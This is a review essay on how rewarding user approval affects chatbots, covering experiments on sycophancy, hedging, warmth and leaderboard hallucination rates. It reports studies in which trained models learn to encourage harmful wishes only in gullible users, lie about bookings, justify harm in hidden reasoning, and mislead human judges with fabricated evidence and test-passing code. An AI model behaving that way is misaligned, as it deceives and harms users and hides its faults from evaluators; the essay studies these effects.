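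Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving the other 98% proper advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the 98%, and encouraging nobody would have lost the approval of the 2%, but a chatbot that could tell the two groups apart could keep the approval of both. It could do this even when the descriptions of users didn't call them gullible, because other differences between the groups also worked as cues.

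Standard tests would probably have missed the problem. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and in the 2% experiment there was no difference. An A/B test that reported only average ratings would have shown an improvement.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the chatbot remained harmful even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Its benchmark scores improved, which made the problem harder to detect.

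They had more success using GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it judged harmful before training. This often reduced bad behaviour, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot trained on filtered conversations stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from borderline ones that got through.

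One trained chatbot could also reason in a hidden space before replying. There it nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, although its training had not included any written reasoning. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who reads it could be reassured.

The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward harmful replies and nothing else in the reward counteracts this. It can't establish how many real users reward such replies.

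### When the rater cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge the results of training. They trained a version of Llama 2 to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. One run used a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and a separate run used one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They also trained a programming model, rewarding it if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

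The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an output came from the original model or the trained one.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
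|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical, while the trained model produced plausible quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the few tests the students thought of. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58% and had a mistake that was easier to find.

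These results became less convincing when other researchers looked at the code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model hadn't seen the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

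They then fixed the problems in the Chatbot Arena version by giving both the model and the reward model the full story, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and letting the model reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full story accounted for most of the gain. But even with the shortened stories, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had in their rerun of the original set-up.

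The re-examination is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the tests with human judges. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where the training program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen's team defended the missing story as realistic, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument. Carroll also co-led the study of simulated users, which had cited Wen and colleagues' result in support of its own.

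The human judgements still show that wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues trained became more convincing. But the training gave those models little chance to earn a reward by being right, so the experiment is better evidence about rewards that don't reflect whether an answer is correct than about RLHF in general. Consistent with this, when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

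Users who can't check an answer, such as the guessed birthday, have much the same limitation as the faulty reward model. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it immediately, so their rating is better evidence of whether the answer was correct.

### Training for warmth

User approval might also affect accuracy indirectly, by making a model friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of friendliness without using approval as a reward. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations to sound warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to imitate the rewrites.

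The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The larger range in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, doesn't describe the average effect on plain questions.

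The gap between warm and original models also depended on what the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Since the warm models were already less accurate on plain questions, sycophancy explains only part of those 11 points.

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also did as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one, whose knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. These checks make it likely that the warm style caused the errors, although the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in other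 ways.

Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to associate warmth with inaccuracy from human conversation, in which people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths to be kind. If so, a company could reduce accuracy by rewarding a friendly tone even if none of its raters preferred false answers. The experiment doesn't show that friendliness must reduce accuracy. The researchers propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, but they haven't tested this.

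### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used rewards closer to commercial ones. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two versions for each one. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 audience members with different personalities, who explained their thoughts and picked a favourite.

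In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other method, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but their reward depended only on winning.

The trained models usually won more often than the originals, though not by much. With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time, and Llama's campaign statements won 54.9%. GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content, and the table shows the share it flagged before and after training with the second method.

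| Type of content | Qwen before → after | Llama before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| False claims in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| False claims in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

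El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's posts, by contrast, became more popular and less often false. Some of the other changes were tiny. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by about four in 1,024, and its pitches hardly sold any better.

The false claims were often small embellishments. A trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave a bombing's death toll as 80, although the article said at least 78. Details like these make a text sound better informed, and a simulated shopper who sees only the pitch has no reason to rate it lower for them.

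El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions by the original and trained Llama models. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, so its advantage wasn't limited to simulated buyers. The test didn't measure whether the descriptions misled people. The experiment also lacks a control like the cold models in the warmth study. Comparing the trained models with ones trained on randomly chosen texts would have shown how much of the change came from competition rather than from retraining itself.

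### Rewards that reduced sycophancy

Selecting responses with a reward model can also reduce sycophancy. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) studied Starling, an openly available reward model trained entirely on AI-generated preferences. They asked the chatbot OpenChat-3.5 to comment on poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often each remark made the feedback more positive. They then used best-of-N sampling, which generates N comments and keeps the one Starling scored highest. As N increased, the selected comments became less sycophantic.

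Papadatos and Freedman repeated the test with UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on both human and AI-generated preferences, and sycophancy rose. The chatbot and the selection method were the same, so the reward model probably caused the difference. They suggest that Starling, the smaller reward model, may have avoided a bias found in human ratings or may have been too small to learn it. They can't tell which, because the two reward models differed in both size and training data.

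Starling is only a partial counterexample. Its developers had also used it to train OpenChat-3.5 with reinforcement learning, and the resulting chatbot was slightly more sycophantic than the original. Best-of-N sampling only picks from a model's existing responses, while reinforcement learning changes the model, and its effects also depend on the training prompts. A reward model that looks safe under one method may therefore not be safe under the other.

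Papadatos and Freedman also changed the reward itself. They trained a small classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted its score from the reward. With the corrected UltraRM reward, more selection made the chatbot less sycophantic rather than more. Because the researchers changed nothing else, this is some of the clearest evidence that the reward can cause the behaviour. However, they tested the method only on feedback about poems.

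Training on human preferences can also make models more accurate, as it did in the corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, ordinary RLHF usually improved accuracy too, but the models' stated confidence became less reliable. A company could therefore see its model answer more questions correctly while users have less reason to trust how sure it sounds.

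How far these effects carry over to commercial chatbots depends partly on what else the company rewards. Williams and colleagues rewarded only approval in their main experiments, whereas Meta's trial of heart reactions also rewarded helpfulness and safety and gave hearts a weight of at most 0.3. Under the RLHF formula, that weight would reduce the 148-fold amplification in the earlier example to about 4.5-fold, before counting any reward for accuracy. But Williams and colleagues expect larger models and stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. Apart from Meta's hearts, the only reward in these experiments known to have shaped a company's released chatbot is Claude 2's, which increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

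## Experiments with users: do people prefer confident and agreeable answers?

Training on approval makes a model overconfident or sycophantic only if people approve of confident and agreeable answers. Approval can mean rating an answer highly, trusting it, or returning to the chatbot. The user with the birthday card might do all three after getting a guessed date, and still send the card on the wrong day. The most useful experiments therefore measure how well people decide, as well as what they think of the chatbot.

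### How people judge whether an answer is right

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell when a chatbot is right. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, while a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants couldn't see the models' internal probabilities.

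On the exam questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, the average gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy was about 29 percentage points. People also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they were more confident in the right answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75–78% of the time, so they contained useful information about errors that readers couldn't get from the explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

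The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50–63% right. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so people's high confidence in them would be justified more often. But people might still find the remaining mistakes hard to spot.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Long ones, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, inspired more confidence than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which inspired more than a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A company that rewarded a model for being trusted could therefore end up with longer explanations that were no more informative.

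A chatbot doesn't have to claim certainty to be trusted. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply. The participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones only about 10% of the time. They relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often as on confident ones, so users will probably take an answer with no hedge as a confident one.

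### When a hedge leads to better decisions

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings from cases where the two matched, such as an "I am not sure" explanation for an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at spotting its errors.

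But participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer may be wrong doesn't help much when people have no better answer and no way to find one.

Hedges helped more in an experiment that let people check the AI's answers. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 American crowd-workers eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen so that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing was right on four and wrong on four. One group had no AI, and the others saw Copilot's answers with links to sources. For two of those groups, the researchers added a hedge to some of the answers.

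| What participants saw | Correct final answers | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but..." | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but..." | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 74.2% | n/a |

The "I'm not sure" hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system again. A company that tracked only willingness to return would have removed them. The "It's not clear" hedges didn't reduce willingness, but their gain in accuracy was too small to rule out chance. Neither hedge changed how competent and trustworthy people thought the system was, even though "I'm not sure" made them less willing to return.

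Most of the benefit of hedging came from questions that Copilot got wrong. On those, people who saw its answers without hedges were right only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. Hedges closed part of this gap, even though the researchers hadn't matched them closely to Copilot's errors. Hedges would probably help less with a system that was wrong on fewer than half of the questions.

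People's explanations for the hedges suggest why the two wordings had different effects. Among those who saw "I'm not sure", 21% attributed the uncertainty to the system's limitations, compared with only 7% of those who saw "It's not clear". The second group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources.

### Do raters prefer certainty or dislike doubt?

If people are less likely to return to a chatbot that hedges, they may also rate hedged answers lower. Zhou and colleagues looked for this in four public datasets of the kind developers use to train reward models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. They searched the preferred and rejected texts in each comparison for hedges and expressions of certainty.

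Hedges were more common in the losing texts than in the winning ones (5.02% against 4.47%), and expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the losing texts too (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Raters seem to have disliked doubt without particularly liking certainty.

This preference is much weaker than the 62:38 split in the earlier theoretical example. If raters choose 91 hedged texts for every 100 plain ones, the RLHF formula with β = 0.1 predicts that the share of unhedged answers would rise from 20% to about 39%, compared with 97% in that example. Some of the preference may be justified, since writers who hedge often know less, and Zhou and colleagues didn't compare texts that differed only in the hedge.

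### Uncertain advice from confident advisers

Psychologists studied the same question with human advisers before chatbots became common. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people made forecasts after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mind uncertainty in the advice itself, such as a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. However, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

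People also act on uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 further studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn money for accurate predictions. In one, some participants learned that a statistical model's best guess for an American football game was 45 total points. Others also learned that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Both groups then chose whether to submit the model's prediction or their own. In 11 of the 12 studies, people were at least slightly more likely to follow the advice when it included a range, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. The pattern held whether the advice was good or bad.

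These results fit the medical experiment. A range or a probability gives information about the question, unlike "I'm not sure," which describes the adviser. A chatbot asked for Kalai's birthday could be confident, useful and honest by replying, "I found no record of the date, so any guess would have about a 1 in 365 chance of being right."

But most of the participants were predicting sports results, which nobody can know in advance. Users may be less forgiving of uncertainty when they ask for a birthday or a capital city, because they assume a good source would know the answer.

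Competition between advisers can also favour false precision. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had advisers sell their advice to other participants. The advisers were overconfident, and their overconfidence helped them sell. They were more overconfident when they competed for customers than when each had only one potential customer.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a blog account of the research, describes a game in which people paid for help guessing weights. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not the advice itself. Advisers gave more precise answers as the game went on. Buyers started to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but confidence still influenced their choices more than past accuracy did.

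These results may differ from Gaertig and Simmons' because people saw different information. Buyers who had to choose before reading any advice could judge advisers by little except their confidence, while Gaertig and Simmons' participants could read the advice and compare it with their own prediction. In their review of earlier research, Gaertig and Simmons also note that people prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily find out who was right. Chatbot users can read the answer before judging it but often can't check it, so neither set of experiments matches their situation exactly.

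### Advice that takes the user's side

The evidence that people like agreement is more direct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got sycophantic replies and those who did not.

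| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute (first experiment) | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The effect on people's judgement was smaller when the conflict was their own, but their preference for the sycophantic chatbot was just as strong. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. In the remaining experiment, people who were told that a human had written the reply rated it more highly than people who thought an AI had written it, but the label made no significant difference to how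 much the sycophancy influenced them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They included no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. This is an important weakness in the comparison, because participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people in the critical group may also have become too willing to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence that agreeable answers lead to worse decisions, because Reddit users had already judged who was at fault.

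In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models, using ordinary chatbots as a comparison. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, chatbots that validated people's views made those views more extreme and more certain than the comparison conditions did. People who talked to them also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People enjoyed disagreeing chatbots less and were less inclined to use them again. As with hedging, part of the commercial pressure may come from users' dislike of unwelcome answers.

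Agreement can mislead even a user who reasons carefully. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer will probably get a yes, and so will someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. Suppose a user is 50% sure that films are getting longer, and assumes that the chatbot agrees with 90% of true beliefs but only 30% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, one agreeing reply should raise the user's confidence to 75%, and three should raise it to 96% if the user treats them as independent. The user's arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot actually agrees with 90% of all beliefs, true or false, its agreement is not evidence and the user's confidence should have stayed at 50%.

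Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or honest, and that sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

### Would users leave a chatbot that says "I don't know"?

Companies have a commercial reason to keep their chatbots from saying "I don't know." A user who gets that answer can ask a rival chatbot the same question within seconds. If the rival guesses wrong and the user doesn't notice the error, the rival may look like the better product. A company that made its chatbot more cautious than its competitors' could therefore lose users even though its information was more accurate.

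The medical experiment gives this objection some support, because "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the system. But every hedged reply in that experiment still contained an answer, as did the uncertain advice in Gaertig and Simmons' football study. A flat refusal to answer might deter people much more. Users might still accept a chatbot that can't answer if it explains what it searched, narrows down the possibilities or suggests where to look.

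Checking for uncertainty also takes computing power. In Kalai and colleagues' method, a model answers twice and compares the results, which roughly doubles the computation per answer. Steyvers and colleagues used a check that needs less computation for trivia questions. They showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability the model assigned to "true". The model has to process the question again but produces only one word. This check might take as much computation as a two-word trivia answer, but it would add relatively little to a long report.

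Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If the user gains 1 from a right answer and loses L from a wrong one, the earlier scoring formula gives a confidence target of L/(1 + L). Someone settling a friendly argument might have an L of 0.25 and want any answer that is more than 20% likely to be right. A pharmacist checking a dose might have an L of 99 and want only answers that are more than 99% likely to be right.

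The same reasoning applies to computing costs. If a business spends $20 correcting each error, a check that prevents one error in every 500 answers saves it 4 cents per answer. The check is worth buying at 1 cent per answer, unless it also blocks too many correct answers. A consumer who never discovers the errors spends nothing correcting them, so the check saves them no money to offset its delay or price.

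Some professional users ask for more caution. Experts interviewed by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) want language models to show humility before they advise clinicians. Marc Succi, a doctor at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, criticizes many benchmarks for focusing on final answers when real care involves uncertainty and changing information. These opinions about what medicine needs don't show that hospitals would pay more for a cautious model or keep using one that often declined to answer.

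A company wouldn't have to choose one level of caution for everybody. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting stricter thresholds for critical work than for entertainment, for example through the instructions a business gives the model. This would weaken the objection for business products, but free consumer chatbots would still face it, because their users are the ones harmed by errors and often don't know it.

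### What a short session can't measure

Cheng and colleagues' live-chat study took about 20 minutes and paid participants $4. Straight after the conversation, participants rated how likely they were to use the chatbot again, before they could find out what happened if they didn't apologise. A user who lost a friend after being advised not to apologise might stop trusting the chatbot, or might blame the friend and return for more support. The experiment can't distinguish between these outcomes.

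Paid participants also have a reason to stay until the end, even if the chatbot annoys them. Real users can leave if it keeps saying "I don't know", and those who remain may be people who value caution. Participants' intention to return is therefore a poor substitute for a count of actual visits. Meta's data on heart reactions included real activity in the second week, but users can give a heart for a joke or a farewell as easily as for agreement or confidence.

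Zhou and colleagues came closer to studying repeated use by having people play 50 rounds of a quiz with an AI. Relying on a correct AI answer earned a point, relying on an incorrect one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead scored nothing. Players learned the result after every round. During the first 20 rounds, the AI gave one group five confident answers that were wrong and another group five hedged answers that were right. In the remaining 30 rounds, it was always confident when right and hedged when wrong for both groups. The players who had seen needless hedges recovered and made the right choice 98% of the time, while those who had seen confident mistakes reached only 86%.

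That result suggests that early overconfidence could damage users' trust in a company more than early caution would. But each group had only about 25 players, who took the whole quiz in one sitting and learned of every mistake immediately. Over months of ordinary use, people would discover some errors late and others never, so an overconfident chatbot could keep its reputation much longer than it did in the quiz. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to a more or less cautious version for several months and counting their visits. It would also need to check a sample of the answers they relied on, because visits don't measure the quality of the advice.

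## Measurements of released models and the leaderboards that rank them

A hedge can warn readers only if models tend to hedge when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested whether they do by putting 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and two of Google's Gemma models. The researchers didn't ask for a confidence level and looked only at the hedges that the models added unprompted, which are what an ordinary user sees.

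Each question had a complete version and a version that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible reply to the incomplete version is usually to ask who or what is meant. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise answered.

| | Complete question | Subject left out |
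|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Answers that were wrong | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |

The small rise in hedging could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned that something was missing or stated what the model had assumed.

Across both forms, 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge, compared with 88.9% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% of the time, compared with 40%). If a reader were given a right answer and a wrong one, guessed that the more hedged answer was wrong, and tossed a coin when they were equally hedged, the reader would be correct 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

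Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely", and most of the rest were plain statements. But Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on plain answers about as much as on confident ones. Sadi and colleagues counted answers with weak hedges such as "likely" as unhedged, so their 75.3% figure is somewhat too high. They also told the models to answer concisely, which may have reduced hedging, and ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting.

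The error rates depend heavily on the questions. Some came from a test designed to draw wrong answers from models, and 14 referred to answer options that the models never saw. The share of errors without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Because the study covered no proprietary models, it doesn't show how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini hedge their mistakes.

Two raters agreed closely on which replies were correct, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so Sadi and colleagues had to relabel 247 replies as abstentions. Binary grading on a benchmark scores such requests in much the same way, but nobody corrects the scores afterward.

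### A small penalty reverses a ranking

In the theory section's SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini moves ahead of o4-mini when a point is subtracted for each error. In a different run, which Kalai and colleagues reported in 2025, a far smaller penalty is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | 0.05 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | 20.3 |
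| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | 20.7 |

For every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than GPT-5-thinking-mini but got only two more right. If a correct answer earns one point, a penalty of 0.05 points per error is enough to give o4-mini the lower score. That penalty corresponds to a confidence target of about 5%. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer GPT-5-thinking-mini.

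### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a ranking that does penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test behind it, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public. The new version has 3,000 questions, and models answer them without web search or other tools.

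The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. In the earlier formula, this corresponds to a penalty of one point per error and a confidence target of 50%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which includes those it answered partially or not at all. By this definition, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 75/76, or 99%, and GPT-5-thinking-mini's would be 26/78, or 33%.

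The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to get right, so it is not the chance that an answer is false. A model that got 99 questions right and the hundredth wrong would have a rate of 100%. A model can also have a very low rate and know very little. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

Companies' own figures can differ widely from independent ones. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, later the same day, 2%. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available models' performance. Artificial Analysis gave Astra a rate of 51%, but it chose hard questions and leaves right answers out of the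 denominator, so its figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's. Still, a customer's impression of the model would depend heavily on which figure they saw.

### How often the newest models guess

Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the current version, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. These figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong and about 9% were partial or missing. Its hallucination rate is therefore around 57%, give or take several points for rounding. GPT-6.2 Astra is second on accuracy, with a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). When these two models fail to answer a question correctly, they give a wrong answer more than half the time, rather than a partial answer or none.

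Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but Argon's caution comes with fewer correct answers. No model had a net score above 48 when version 1.1 launched. With a 4% hallucination rate, Argon must therefore have answered at most about half of the questions correctly. The table assumes exactly half, the best case for Argon.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or none | No penalty | 1 point off | 3 points off | 9 points off |
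|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (at best) | 50 | 2 | 48 | 50 | 48 | 44 | 32 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly better for someone who can tolerate a few errors. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 75%, Fable 5.2 and Argon are roughly level, and with a penalty of nine points Argon is far ahead. The comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, which might abstain more often if the question stated a high penalty.

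A company can also raise accuracy by making a model answer more often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions on the first version of the test and got 67.2% right, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score didn't change. On a leaderboard that counted only right answers, it would have looked like an improvement. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 also scored higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by 7 points, but answered more often when unsure, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%.

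According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. Developers can therefore sometimes reduce wrong answers without losing correct ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% isn't necessarily a step back, because the questions changed between the two measurements.

Net scores have also risen a great deal. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above zero, giving almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

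The rate that Artificial Analysis describes as a measure of guessing can also include wrong answers that aren't guesses, because a model may have learned a false claim from its training text and repeat it with high internal confidence. Distinguishing these errors from guesses would require the model's probability for each answer, but the test records only whether the model answered and whether it was right.

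### Do rankings now penalise errors?

Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed in June 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know". Artificial Analysis has since moved partway towards penalizing hallucinations. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests into a single score. One of them, AA-Omniscience, makes up 15% of that score, with accuracy counting for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%.

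If GPT-6.2 Astra had kept its accuracy and cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 4%, its score on the Index would have risen by 2.75 points, which is more than half of its 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra.

Using the two parts separately, instead of the net score, can lower a very accurate model's total when it answers another question, even correctly. With 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones out of 100, Fable 5.2 earns 7.9 points for accuracy and about 2.14 for avoiding hallucinations, or 10.04 in total. If it correctly answered one of the nine questions it left unanswered, it would earn 8.0 for accuracy, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, reducing the second part to 2.0 and the total to 10.0. The rule is more sensible for a model with 50 right and 2 wrong, where a guess raises the expected total if it is more than about 51% likely to be right.

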